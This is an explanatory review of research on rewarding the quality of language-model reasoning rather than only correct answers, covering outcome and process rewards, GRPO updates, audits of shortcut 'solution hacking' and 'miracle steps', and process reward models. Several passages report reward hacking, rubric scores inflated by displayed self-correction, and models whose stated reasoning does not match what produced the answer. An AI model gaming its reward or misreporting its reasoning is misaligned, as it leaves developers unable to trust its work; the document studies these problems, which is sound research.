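# Rewarding the quality of AI reasoning, not only correct answers

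## Right answers, flawed reasoning, and the proposal to reward the reasoning

Language models that solve hard problems usually write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers improve these models with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems, a program scores each attempt, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. In mathematics and programming, the score usually depends on whether the final answer is correct. Because flawed reasoning can still lead to a correct answer, researchers have also proposed scoring the reasoning for soundness, economy, use of evidence and other qualities, and using that score in training.

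A puzzle about circles shows how flawed reasoning can reach a right answer. Straight lines join every pair of points on a circle, dividing the inside into regions. For one, two, three and four points, the greatest possible numbers of regions are 1, 2, 4 and 8. Suppose two solvers know these numbers and must find the greatest number for five points.

One of them derives a formula. The empty disc is a single region. Each new chord adds one region, plus one more for every earlier chord that it crosses. There are C(n,2) chords, where C(n,2) is the number of ways to choose two points out of n. Any four points produce exactly one crossing, so there are C(n,4) crossings, provided that no three chords meet at the same spot. This gives

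regions = C(n,4) + C(n,2) + 1

and for five points 5 + 10 + 1 = 16. The other solver looks at 1, 2, 4, 8, assumes that the count doubles each time, and also writes 16. At six points they part ways. The formula gives 15 + 15 + 1 = 31, which is the truth, and doubling gives 32. By ten points the true count is 256 and the doubling solver is at 512.

A teacher who marks only the answer to the five-point question gives both solvers full marks. An automatic grader does the same, so training on its grades strengthens the doubling habit as much as the deriving habit. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency*, note that a correct answer can come from an abstraction that transfers to new problems, a memorised pattern, a brittle heuristic, a long search, or many guesses with a good way of picking among them. They accept accuracy as a measure of whether a system solved the task,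 but it doesn't show how the system did so, or therefore whether it will still succeed when the task changes. Model behaviour gives this worry some support. Li, Kargupta and colleagues (2025) begin *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, a study of 192,000 pieces of model reasoning, with the observation that models solve complex problems yet fail on simpler variants.

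Asking about six points as well exposes the shortcut in this puzzle. But someone has to know, or stumble on, the case where the shortcut fails, and for most problems in a training set nobody has looked for one. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) point out in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* that bad reasoning is easy to filter out when the answer is wrong but much harder to find when the answer is right. They have in mind a tutoring system, where students come to learn the steps.

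### Scoring the answer and scoring the steps

A model's reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text it writes while working towards an answer. A rollout is one complete attempt at a problem, including the trace and the answer.

An outcome reward depends only on whether the final answer is correct. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes it as a function that equals 1 when a verifier accepts the answer and 0 otherwise. The verifier can be a simple program that compares a number with the known solution or runs submitted code against test cases. Researchers call training with such checks "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards," and *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes it as widely adopted.

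The Chinese company DeepSeek gave a well-known demonstration of it. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes training a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero with one reward for correct answers and another for putting the trace between the required tags. Neither reward measured the quality of the reasoning. The developers left that out deliberately because they suspected that human ideas of good reasoning would keep the model from finding better ones of its own. Anyone who wants to reward reasoning has to address that concern as well as the circle puzzle.

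A process reward depends on how the model reached its answer. In the textbook's version it is a sum over steps,

R = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T

where r_t is the score of step t, given the problem and the steps so far. Written out, the doubling solution has perhaps three steps: the counts so far are 1, 2, 4, 8; each new point doubles the count; so five points give 16. To score them one needs a rule for what makes a step bad. Uesato and colleagues asked human annotators to mark the first step that states something false, or that a solver would have to undo in order to reach the correct solution. Every step from there on counts as incorrect. By that rule the doubling solution fails at its second step, and its conclusion fails too, although 16 is the right number.

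Human annotation of this kind is expensive, so developers usually use another model instead, either a process reward model trained to score steps or a general-purpose language model acting as a judge, often with a rubric (a written list of criteria). *VeriGate* (2026), a proposal for combining outcome and process rewards, describes outcome rewards as reliable and hard to cheat when the verifier is trustworthy, but sparse, because a trace of several thousand words gets a single number that doesn't show which part deserved it. Process rewards carry more information per rollout, but they come from a learned model that can be biased or miscalibrated. Training against that model invites reward hacking, in which the score goes up without any improvement in what it should measure. *DeepSeek-R1* gives reward hacking as the reason for using no learned reward models in its reasoning training.

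### How a score changes the model

The circle puzzle also shows what a reward does to a model once somebody has computed it. A common method is the group-relative update, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced as Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. For each problem the model produces a group of rollouts, 64 of them in that work and 16 in the training of DeepSeek-R1. Each rollout i receives a reward r_i, and the method converts the reward into an advantage:

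A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training then makes rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and rollouts with a negative advantage less likely. The full method also limits how much a single update can change the model.

Suppose a model attempts the five-point question sixteen times. Six attempts derive the formula, six double, and four get the answer wrong. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each wrong attempt has an advantage of −1.73, and each correct one has an advantage of 0.58, whether it used the formula or doubling. In the outcome version, every token (a word or part of a word) in an attempt carries the same advantage, so training reinforces the sentence "each new point doubles the count" along with the number 16. On the six-point question,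 doubling gives the wrong answer. With the same mix of attempts, only the six derivations earn a reward. Their advantage is 1.29, and that of the doubling attempts falls to −0.77.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), another textbook, points out that dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to problems on which nearly all rollouts succeed or nearly all fail. If one rollout in sixteen is correct, its advantage is 3.87, nearly seven times what a correct rollout earned on the five-point question above. This helps when the lone success is a real discovery, but a fluke is reinforced just as strongly. If all sixteen rollouts are correct, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the problem, however poor some of the reasoning was. The original update also has a bias that can favour longer responses. *OR Else* (2026) credits a variant called Dr.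 GRPO with finding and correcting it.

*DeepSeekMath* also gives a process version. A process reward model scores every step of every rollout, and the method normalises all the scores together, again by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. A token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores for its own step and all later steps. In the doubling solution, the false second step now gets its own low score. That score also lowers the advantage of the true first step, because the first step's sum includes it. So even perfect step scores don't assign blame perfectly, but they do let the update treat the two solvers differently on the five-point question.

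### What "metacognition" means in this field

Many proposals to reward reasoning use the psychological term metacognition, which means monitoring one's own thinking and making adjustments in response. The psychologist John Flavell wrote about "metacognitive knowledge" in 1979, and Nelson and Narens (1990), in *Metamemory*, described metacognition as two levels with information flowing between them. The object level does the work, such as learning a list of words, and the meta-level contains a model of that work. Information flows up to the model through monitoring and back down through control, which starts, continues or stops an activity. They compare monitoring and control to the listening and speaking ends of a telephone handset.

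Monitoring and control are both necessary, and monitoring can be poor. In one of Nelson and Narens's experiments, people studied each item at their own pace and were told to continue until they were sure of perfect recall. They then recalled 49% of the items. They could control their studying, but they relied on a poor judgment of their own memory to do so. Nelson and Narens therefore treat introspective reports as data to be explained, much as an optician studies a telescope's distortions instead of simply looking through it.

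Research on language models uses the word "metacognition" much more broadly than psychology does. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, finds no agreed definition and a wide variety of uses, many of them only loosely related to the psychology. Researchers tend to use the word for three quite different activities.

One way to reward reasoning is to have a separate model grade the finished trace, so the model in training doesn't have to assess itself. *Judge Before Answer* (2025), which concerns questions with false premises, adds a reward of this kind because a model may reach a correct answer through a flawed or coincidental chain of thought. The judge checks whether the trace is coherent and relevant to the question, and whether its steps support the conclusion.

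Self-evaluation is closer to what the psychologists meant. A model estimates how likely its answer is to be correct, or whether its current approach is working, and a researcher can compare the estimate with the facts. Liu and colleagues treat sensitivity and calibration as separate measures. Sensitivity is how well a model's confidence distinguishes its right answers from its wrong ones, and calibration is how closely that confidence matches the actual chance of being right. A model that reports 90% confidence in every answer and is right 90% of the time has good calibration overall but no sensitivity.

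A model's reasoning may also include displayed reflection, which is text that looks like self-monitoring. Partway through an algebra problem, DeepSeek-R1-Zero wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and went back over its steps. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the word "wait" suddenly became more frequent at one point in training. The reflection may help the model, but the word alone does not show that it does. Testing this would require checking whether the model goes back more often when it has made an error, and whether going back fixes the error. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* warns that rubric scores tend to reward visible effort such as self-correction and re-verification, which a model can produce more of without improving its answers.

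A single project can involve more than one of these. In *Metacognition as Reward* (2026), a large external model grades the metacognitive process that a trained model writes out, and separately grades whether the answer is correct. A higher grade for the process shows only that the external model rated the written reflection more highly. The trained model may well also be better at evaluating itself, but checking that requires a separate measurement.

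### The proposal to reward strategy and output together

*Imagining and building wise machines* (Johnson, Karimi and colleagues, 2026), an opinion article by psychologists and computer scientists, argues for training the reasoning directly. It defines wisdom as the set of strategies people use on problems they can't solve by calculation, because values conflict, nobody can assign probabilities, or the situation is unlike anything seen before. Some of these are object-level strategies, such as rules of thumb, which produce candidate answers. People use metacognitive strategies to manage the object-level ones: to seek out missing information, choose between strategies that conflict, and check whether the result is plausible. In one of the article's examples, a leading cardiologist consults a junior colleague because he knows the patient's history better than she does. "Trust your judgment"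 and "trust knowledgeable experts" are both sensible rules, and her skill lies in recognizing which one fits the case.

They object that ordinary training minimises a loss (a measure of error) defined over a model's outputs and not over its reasoning. Training may select for good strategies indirectly, but developers find it hard to know which strategies it has selected, and an output may please a human judge for the wrong reasons. The result could be a system that often copies the decisions a wise person would make but lacks the metacognition behind them. This objection needs a small amendment for models that write traces, because the group-relative update acts on every token and so does change the trace. But with a pure outcome reward, the update contains no information about whether the trace was good.

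Johnson and colleagues suggest two remedies. A developer could train the model in two stages, first to select the right strategy (for example, to recognise when a question calls for intellectual humility) and then to carry it out. Alternatively, the developer could have the model produce both a strategy and an output for each case, and reward it only when the combination is correct. The developer could judge correctness by what a wise human would do, or by how acceptable people find the model's explanation of its choice.

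On the five-point question, the second remedy rewards the solver who derives 16 but not the solver who doubles. It also gives no reward for a sound derivation with an arithmetic slip. This makes it stricter than adding a reasoning score to an outcome reward, where an elegant trace with a wrong answer could still earn part of the total. The two-stage remedy is more lenient, because a model can get credit for choosing a good approach before it can execute it well. But if the developer rewards only answers in the second stage, doubling is rewarded again whenever it happens to work, and the model could gradually lose what it learned in the first stage.

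Both remedies depend on somebody knowing the correct strategy. A mathematician can identify it for the problem about chords in a circle, but competent people will disagree about how to approach a family quarrel over money, another of the article's examples. Johnson and colleagues care most about problems of this second kind. Another problem is that the reward applies to the strategy the model states, which might not be the one it used to reach its answer. The article cites evidence that models' explanations often don't match what produced the answer.

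The article also raises a more basic doubt, that training alone may never bring current models up to a human standard of metacognition, just as a squirrel will not start talking however much speech it hears. Language models produce one token at a time, and within each pass no information flows from later layers of the network back to earlier ones, so on this view the architecture has to change. The argument seems weaker for models that write long reasoning traces, because each written step goes back into the input and the model can respond to it. The article itself describes chain-of-thought prompting as metacognitive in this sense. It reports no experiments on the question.

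### Which qualities to reward

"Good reasoning" is too vague to compute, so each proposal measures something more specific. The main candidates are soundness, efficiency, evidential support, transfer and accurate self-monitoring. A judge's instructions can cover several of these. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) uses a form on which a language model marks whether a trace's logical steps are valid, whether it cites evidence and whether its confidence is well calibrated. The model also rates the trace as concise, verbose or insufficient, and flags shortcuts and lucky guesses.

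These qualities can favour different solvers. Soundness favours the one who derives the formula, while efficiency alone favours the one who doubles and gets the right answer in three short lines. The judge's prompt in *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026) penalises redundant steps and irrelevant tangents even when they lead to the correct result, and calls for effort proportionate to the problem's difficulty. That is reasonable for a trace that is already sound, but as the only reward it would reinforce unsound reasoning like the doubling here, which is why the prompt scores factual accuracy and logical rigour separately. Evidential support, meaning whether a trace's claims rest on facts the solver was given or has checked, also counts against doubling, because four cases are weak support for a rule about every n.

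Transfer is the continued success of a way of reasoning on problems that share a structure but differ on the surface, and a judge cannot assess it from a single trace. Kim and Kim propose testing it by changing the problem. Good reasoning should carry over when the relevant structure stays the same, as when five points on the circle become six, and should change when the structure does. If the six points are equally spaced, for example, three chords meet at the centre, one region disappears, and the count is 30. A solver who has only memorised the formula will still answer 31, but one who remembers why it holds will notice that it no longer applies, because it requires that no three chords meet at one point inside the circle.

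Accurate self-monitoring can be present when the other qualities are missing. A solver who gets 16 by doubling and adds that this is a guess from four cases has reasoned badly but assessed the reasoning well. That remark is more useful than the 16 to someone deciding whether to rely on the same solver's answer for six points.

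## Whether rewarding answers alone already improves reasoning

The proposal to reward reasoning rests on the claims that models often reach right answers by bad methods, as the doubling solver did, and that rewarding only correct answers doesn't fix this. Plenty of evidence now supports the first claim. The second is harder to test, and some researchers argue that it is wrong.

### An audit of right answers

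In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) audited 3,528 solutions that eleven models wrote to hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. The problems came from competitions and from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult expert questions. The researchers looked for "solution hacking", where a solution reaches the right answer but, at an essential step, uses a shortcut instead of the reasoning the problem is meant to test. The model might search numerically, extrapolate from a few cases, or recall a plausible answer and check that it fits.

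In one chemistry problem, a model had to identify a thallium salt that is 81% metal by mass. It recalled thallium sulfate, confirmed that the percentage matched, and stopped. It never computed the percentages for thallium carbonate (87%) or thallium nitrate (77%), so it had no basis for ruling them out. Trying candidates is not a hack in itself. The audit counts as legitimate a solution to a similar problem that first derived an equation from the data, then tried iron and used the equation to rule out the other candidates.

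The audit also flags some reasoning that looks sound. In one of its main examples, the task is to find six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. The model took the sixth root, tested nearby odd numbers for primality, and multiplied runs of primes until one matched. Ren and colleagues object that the model used a search instead of the intended number theory. But a whole number has only one factorisation into primes, so a matching product proves the answer correct. The audit therefore measures how often models avoid the intended method, and an unknown share of the reasoning it flags is valid.

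To calibrate the audit, 21 annotators with PhD-level expertise labelled 300 solutions, with one annotator per solution. Ren and colleagues then built an automatic judge from three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) that vote on each solution. If one of the three wrote the solution, it doesn't vote, and the other two must agree before the solution counts as hacked. The judge matched the experts on 75.4% of the solutions. It missed 39% of the hacks the experts had confirmed and wrongly flagged 17% of the clean solutions.

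Ren and colleagues call all their rates lower bounds because the judge missed more hacked solutions than it falsely flagged. The error rates alone don't justify that, since the expert sample deliberately contained many suspicious solutions, and a judge with these error rates would overcount wherever fewer than about 30% of solutions were really hacked. They support the claim better with a separate calculation, in which they reweighted the expert labels to match the full collection, using an earlier version of the judge and the three models whose work the experts had seen. The estimated rate rose in every subject, in mathematics from 31% to about 37%.

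Among answers credited as correct, the judge flagged 8.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 11.0% for Kimi-K3, 21.0% for GPT-5.5, 23.7% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 44.1% for GPT-4.1, which the audit included as a deliberately weak reference. If the flagged answers are discounted, GPT-5.5 falls from 48.1% correct to 38.0% and loses first place to Kimi-K3, at 41.7%. Gemini's low figure is probably due partly to the voting rule, since its solutions need a unanimous vote of two judges to be flagged, while those of most other models need only two votes out of three. Counting right and wrong answers together, the share of solutions flagged also rose with difficulty, from 2.2% on textbook problems to 28.3% on competition problems and 37.4% on Humanity's Last Exam.

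Ren and colleagues conjecture that outcome rewards cause this behaviour, since guessing and checking is always better than giving up if only the final answer counts. They did not train any models to test this, and their comparison of successive model versions gives it mixed support at best. The flagged share fell from 49.5% to 37.0% between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4, and from 50.3% to 20.4% between Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7, before rising to 35.2% with Opus 4.8. Developers change many things between versions, so the effect of the reward can't be isolated from these trends.

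In another experiment, they told three models that shortcuts would count as failure and allowed them to decline a problem. Under the strictest wording, the models declined 22.5% of the problems, the flagged share fell from 22.3% to 6.9%, and accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%. The share of answers that were both correct and clean also fell, from 34.7% to 31.3%, so on most of these problems the models had no sound derivation to use instead. On competition mathematics, where the models were capable of solving more of the problems, one of the other wordings raised the share of correct and clean answers from 51.9% to 56.2%. A process reward faces the same limit, because a group-relative update can only reinforce sound reasoning that appears in at least some rollouts.

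### Miracle steps

In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) first trained a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base from Alibaba's Qwen family, with an outcome reward. Four annotators then sorted its flawed solutions that had right answers into six types. Some solutions divided by a quantity without checking that it wasn't zero, and others generalised from a few cases. In another type, the miracle step, a derivation goes wrong but the correct result appears anyway. One solution sets up a false equation, solves it to get x = −827, and on the next line gives the correct answer, x = 73.

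Mang and colleagues investigated where such answers come from by making the model answer without writing any reasoning and collecting its 64 most likely answers. Depending on the benchmark, these included the correct answer for 33% to 73% of problems. They included it for 83% of problems with miracle steps and 63% of problems with other kinds of flawed solution. Answers in the AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 64 random guesses would include the correct one only 6.4% of the time. Mang and colleagues suspect that the model had memorised many answers before this training began, but they acknowledge that their evidence is only a correlation.

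They then replaced the outcome reward with a rubric reward. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a ten-point marking scheme for each training problem, and a small reward model learned to score solutions against it as Gemini would. The rest of the training stayed the same. Given 1,024 attempts at each problem from the 2024 AIME, the outcome-trained model produced at least one correct and sound solution for 26.7% of the problems, and the rubric-trained model did so for 62.6%. The competition has only 30 problems, so the difference is about eleven problems. Miracle steps fell from 175 to 50, and neglected conditions such as the unchecked division fell from 232 to 113. Errors with no effect on the answer rose from 67 to 118, which Mang and colleagues attribute to longer solutions having more room for mistakes.

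Gemini wrote the rubrics, supplied the scores that trained the reward model, and judged the final solutions, so the trained model may partly have learned to produce solutions that Gemini rates highly. Human checks reduce this worry, because Gemini's verdicts agreed well with those of experts and did not favour the rubric-trained model. But Mang and colleagues concede that they can't separate the benefit of the rubrics from the benefit of having a strong model as teacher. Their main comparison also shows only that training with the rubric reward left fewer miracle steps than training with the outcome reward did. The outcome reward may still have made miracle steps rarer than they were before training.

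### The 2022 comparison

Uesato and colleagues had compared the two kinds of feedback three years earlier, using a 70-billion-parameter model on primary-school word problems. In the outcome version, the model saw five worked examples, wrote its own solutions, and trained on those that reached the right answer. In the process version, it learned to imitate complete solutions written by people. This is process feedback in a broad sense, because nobody scored the model's own steps.

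The two versions gave wrong final answers at nearly the same rate, 23.5% for outcome feedback and 22.3% for process feedback. Human raters found at least one bad step in 19.8% of the outcome version's correctly answered solutions and in 11.4% of the process version's. These figures are noisy. The first ranges from 7.9% if both raters had to object to 31.7% if one was enough, and the second ranges from 4.8% to 18.0%. Some of the errors were also odd wording more than bad mathematics. For example, one solution gets from 6 masks a day to 12 in two days with the sentence "Tyrion goes out 6 face masks every day."

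Adding outcome training to the model trained to imitate people lowered its answer error from 22.3% to 20.2%. Its rate of reasoning errors went from 11.4% to 12.1%, a change well within the noise. So in this experiment, rewarding correct answers improved the model's answers without noticeably changing its reasoning.

In the same work, however, Uesato and colleagues trained a reward model to predict only whether a solution would end in the right answer. Its step-by-step predictions agreed with human judgments of the steps 85% of the time, but with the actual outcomes only 77% of the time. When they used this model to choose which solutions to train on, instead of checking the answers directly, reasoning errors fell from 12.4% to 5.5%. Data about outcomes can therefore contain a good deal of information about steps, but how much of it the model learns depends on the training method. Uesato and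 colleagues warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer.

### The argument that outcome rewards favour sound reasoning

If wrong steps usually spoil the answer, then rewarding answers should favour right steps. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, turn this thought into a theorem about the group-relative update. Let α be the chance of a right answer when the reasoning is sound, β the chance when it is flawed, p the share of rollouts with sound reasoning, and σ the standard deviation of the rewards. For a large group, the average advantages are

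sound reasoning: (1 − p)(α − β) / σ

flawed reasoning: −p(α − β) / σ

Whenever α is greater than β, the first is positive and the second is negative, so training makes sound reasoning more likely.

Flawed attempts can have a negative average advantage even when one flawed method is rewarded as much as sound reasoning. In the earlier example of six derivations, six doublings and four wrong answers, if the wrong answers also came from bad reasoning, α is 1, β is 0.6 and p is 0.375. The flawed attempts then have an average advantage of −0.35, as the theorem requires, but it is negative only because of the wrong answers. Doubling still gets the same reward as deriving, and once the wrong answers have disappeared, β equals α and learning stops without removing the doubling habit. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that outcome training can reinforce a model's bad habits when these happen to produce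 right answers.

Their experiments address a puzzle about an older measure, Pass@K, which is the chance that at least one of K attempts has the right answer. Yue and colleagues had found that an untrained base model often catches up with its outcome-trained version when K is large. They took this to mean that training only helps a model find solutions it could already produce. Wen and colleagues suspected that many of the base model's late successes were lucky, and proposed a stricter measure called CoT-Pass@K. An attempt succeeds only if both its answer and its reasoning are right. If D of G attempts meet that standard,

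CoT-Pass@K = 1 − C(G − D, K) / C(G, K)

where the fraction is the chance that K attempts drawn at random all fail. On this measure, an outcome-trained version of Qwen2.5-32B stayed well ahead of the base model on the 2024 and 2025 AIME, even at 1,024 attempts. The 2025 result is the more convincing, because that competition took place after the base model's training data ended. On two easier benchmarks the benefit was less apparent, and on a third with many physics problems there was none.

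The reasoning was judged by an 8-billion-parameter language model that DeepSeek had distilled from its much larger R1. Wen and colleagues ran this judge several times on each solution, reported results under lenient and strict voting rules, and checked some of the hardest cases by hand. The gap appeared under every voting rule. However, their definition of correct reasoning requires it to be complete as well as accurate, so a base model that skips steps loses credit even where its thinking is sound. Part of the measured gain could therefore come from writing out more steps, and repeated votes by the same judge wouldn't remove that bias.

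Their own training run supports both sides. The share of correct answers that had correct reasoning began to rise within the first steps of training and kept rising, so the outcome reward did improve the reasoning. But on the easier training questions, nearly all the answers were correct after 180 steps, while a substantial fraction of the reasoning was still flawed. At that point, an outcome reward provides little further training signal. Answers also improved faster than reasoning on the harder questions.

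Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, tested whether a trained model uses its written reasoning. Their first measure cuts the reasoning off at many points and makes the model answer each time. If the model is as sure of its final answer after a few words as after the full reasoning, the reasoning probably contributed little. The second measure checks whether another model can recover an answer from the reasoning without seeing the question. They trained Qwen2.5-3B with outcome rewards on 40 puzzle-like tasks. The first measure fell on 19 tasks and the second on 17, often while accuracy improved.

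Yu and colleagues also trained the same model to answer directly, with no trace. On tasks where both measures had ended up low, direct answering did about as well, with accuracy higher by 0.05 on average. On the remaining tasks, training with a trace gave an advantage of 0.18. So on some tasks the outcome reward improved the answers with hardly any help from the reasoning. When they added either measure to the reward, the traces became more informative and the model relied on them more, while accuracy stayed about the same. Neither measure detects errors, though, so a solver who doubles and relies on that doubling would do well on both.

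### What the theory covers

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, approach the question from statistics. They consider a learner with a fixed collection of recorded attempts. Under process supervision each attempt comes with a score for every step, and under outcome supervision it comes only with the total. Their main theorem bounds the error in judging any new way of acting from the totals alone. Up to a constant, the error is at most

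H^(3/2) × √(C × log(|R|/δ) / n)

where H is the number of steps, n is the number of recorded attempts, |R| is the number of candidate scoring rules and δ is the allowed chance of failure. The important quantity is C, which expresses the coverage condition. For every situation and every choice in it, C limits how much more often the new way of acting may meet that combination than the recorded attempts did. If C is modest, the learner can work out step scores from totals, and step-by-step scoring has no large statistical advantage.

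This result is surprising because errors in two estimated step scores could cancel in the total and go unnoticed. Jia and colleagues show that they can't cancel in every attempt, because different attempts pass through the same situation and then continue in different ways. An error in scoring the first part would therefore show up in some of the totals.

The theorem doesn't cover the problem in the circle puzzle, because it defines the total as the sum of the true step scores. If the doubling solution's three steps score 1, 0 and 0, its total is 1, while a sound three-step solution scores 3, so the totals distinguish the two. But a grader who checks only for the number 16 gives both the same mark. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) states more generally that, with outcome supervision, the only evidence that a step was wrong is a difference in the outcomes that follow. If bad steps lead to right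 answers as often as good ones do, more data of the same kind won't help.

The coverage condition is also much harder to meet for language models than it sounds. In a board game, different sequences of moves often lead to the same position, so we can learn about one game from records of another. Two different traces from a language model never merge in this way, because the model's situation is the entire text so far. Jia and colleagues note that the condition essentially has to hold for whole traces, which can be exponentially more demanding. If the new model makes each of 20 choices in a trace with twice the probability it had in the recorded data, the whole trace becomes about a million times more likely.

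Even where the theorem applies, it leaves out factors that grow as a power of the number of steps, which may matter to a developer. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that, under different assumptions, process supervision needs fewer labelled examples, about 6.7 times fewer for a 20-step chain and 21.7 times fewer for 100 steps. It describes the first figure as compatible with both theorems. Whether such a saving is worthwhile depends on prices, since 20 step labels from an expert may cost far more than seven automatic checks of an answer.

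### How to read a reported gain

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) find in their survey, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, that outcome rewards can outperform step-scoring models during reinforcement learning, partly because step scores are noisier and easier to exploit. An improvement over the untrained model is therefore very weak evidence for a process reward. The process reward should also beat an outcome reward used with the same problems, number of rollouts and amount of training.

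Even a gain over the untrained model may have little to do with what the reward measures. Shao and colleagues found in 2025 that random rewards improved some Qwen models. A random reward contains no information about answers or reasoning, so the improvement must have come from abilities the models already had or from some other effect of the training procedure. This matters for much of the evidence above, because Mang and colleagues, Wen and colleagues and Yu and colleagues all relied mainly on Qwen models. Yu and colleagues also ran their experiments on a Llama model from Meta. More studies should include controls like their direct-answer training.

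A developer could test a process reward by shuffling its reasoning scores among rollouts that gave the same answer to the same problem. This would keep the outcome signal and the overall spread of scores, and remove only the link between each score and the reasoning it graded. If the shuffled scores worked as well as the real ones in more than one model family, the judgments of reasoning would not have caused the gain.

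## Scoring each step of a solution

The best-studied way to reward reasoning is to score a solution one step at a time with a process reward model. To build one, developers collect a language model's solutions, split each into steps, usually at line breaks, and label each step. They then train the process reward model to predict each label from the problem and the solution up to the end of that step. Once trained, it can score unlabelled steps.

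Developers use these scores in best-of-N selection, where a model writes N solutions to a problem and the process reward model picks the one it scores highest. They also use them in reinforcement learning, where the scores become part of the reward. A scoring error in selection leads to one bad pick, but in training the model can learn to repeat whatever the error favours. Much of the evidence for step scoring comes from selection, so it applies only partly to training.

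The choice of label matters because the process reward model learns to predict whatever the labels record. Human annotators can record whether a step is correct, while the cheaper automatic methods mostly record whether right answers tend to follow the step.

### Labels from people

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known set of human labels for solution steps, which was collected at OpenAI. A version of GPT-4 wrote solutions to competition problems from the MATH benchmark, with one step per line. Annotators labeled a step positive if it was correct and easy to verify and brought the solution closer, neutral if it was correct but made no progress, and negative otherwise. For nearly all the data, they stopped labeling a solution at its first negative step. The set, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

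These rules also give the second step of the doubling solution a negative label. The label doesn't depend on the solution's final answer, but the annotators saw the correct answer to each problem, and some of them might be more lenient when the two match.

To rank solutions, Lightman and colleagues used the process reward model to estimate the probability that each step was correct, then multiplied these probabilities together. A solution with three steps at 0.95 each scores 0.86, and one with twenty such steps scores 0.36, so this method is slightly biased against long solutions. Using the lowest step score instead made little difference in their test.

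GPT-4 wrote 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems. The solution with the highest product of step scores had the right answer for 78.2% of the problems. An outcome reward model, which predicts from a whole solution whether its answer is right, did only slightly better than taking the most common answer. On recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions per question, the process reward model chose a right answer 72.9% of the time, the outcome reward model 63.8%, and a majority vote 61.3%. Models have improved so much since 2023 that only the differences between these figures still matter.

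The two reward models had been trained on different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues ran a fairer comparison with smaller models. They used their large process reward model to label solutions and trained every small model on the same ones. At every amount of data, models trained on step labels selected solutions better than models trained on outcome labels. They tried two kinds of outcome label, one that checked only the final answer and one that counted a solution as correct only if the large model accepted all its steps. The second kind worked noticeably better. So some of the benefit of process supervision comes from not counting solutions like the doubling one as correct, and the rest comes from showing where a solution goes wrong.

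Lightman and colleagues also expected a safety benefit, because step labels directly reward reasoning that people endorse. But they never trained the model that wrote the solutions, and they judged each selected solution by its final answer, so their results don't show whether the selected reasoning was sound. Their data also contain few examples like the circle puzzle. Most of the solutions they gave annotators had wrong answers but high scores from the current reward model, because each of these had to contain a mistake that the model had missed. Only about 14% of the labelled solutions ended correctly.

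The process reward model could also miss an error in a plausible sentence. In one problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball in each of five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, and Bob then moves a random ball back. The solution counted five ways for the bags to end up the same, one per colour, but did not account for Bob having two balls of the colour he received. It gave the probability as 1/6 instead of 1/3, and the reward model accepted this answer.

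### Labels from continuations

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced the annotators with a second language model, the completer. Starting from the end of a step, the completer finishes the solution N times, and a program checks the answers. The step then gets one of two labels:

hard label = 1 if at least one continuation reaches the right answer, and 0 otherwise

soft label = (continuations that reach the right answer) / N

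Suppose the completer continues eight times from "each new point doubles the count." All eight continuations double 8 and get the correct answer, 16, so the false step gets a soft label of 1.0. Suppose it also continues eight times from a true step in the other solution, "any four points produce exactly one crossing," but makes an arithmetic mistake in two of the continuations. The true step gets 0.75. On the six-point question, all eight continuations from the doubling step give the wrong answer, 32, so its label drops to 0, although the step was just as false on the earlier question. The label measures how useful a step is for reaching the answer, which can differ from whether the step is valid.

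Wang and colleagues deliberately defined a good step as one with the potential to lead to the correct answer, and accepted that this would introduce some noise. To estimate how much, they labelled 160 steps of primary-school problems by hand. Hard labels from four continuations agreed with the human labels 86% of the time. Agreement fell when they used more continuations, probably because a single success is enough for a positive label. If a completer recovers from a mistake one time in ten, the mistaken step gets a positive label 34% of the time with four continuations and 57% with eight.

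Training Mistral-7B, a small open model, with a process reward model trained on hard labels raised its accuracy from 77.9% to 84.1% on primary-school problems and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH. Training with an outcome reward model instead gave 81.8% and 31.3%. The step scores therefore beat an outcome reward from the same starting point. But that outcome reward was also a learned model's prediction, so the experiment doesn't show that step scores beat a program that checks the answer.

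In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) tried the method on a larger scale at Alibaba and were disappointed. They compared process reward models trained on continuation labels, on labels from a language model acting as a judge, and on the human labels of PRM800K. They tested the models on best-of-8 selection and on ProcessBench, where a model has to find the first wrong step in a solution or recognise that there is none.

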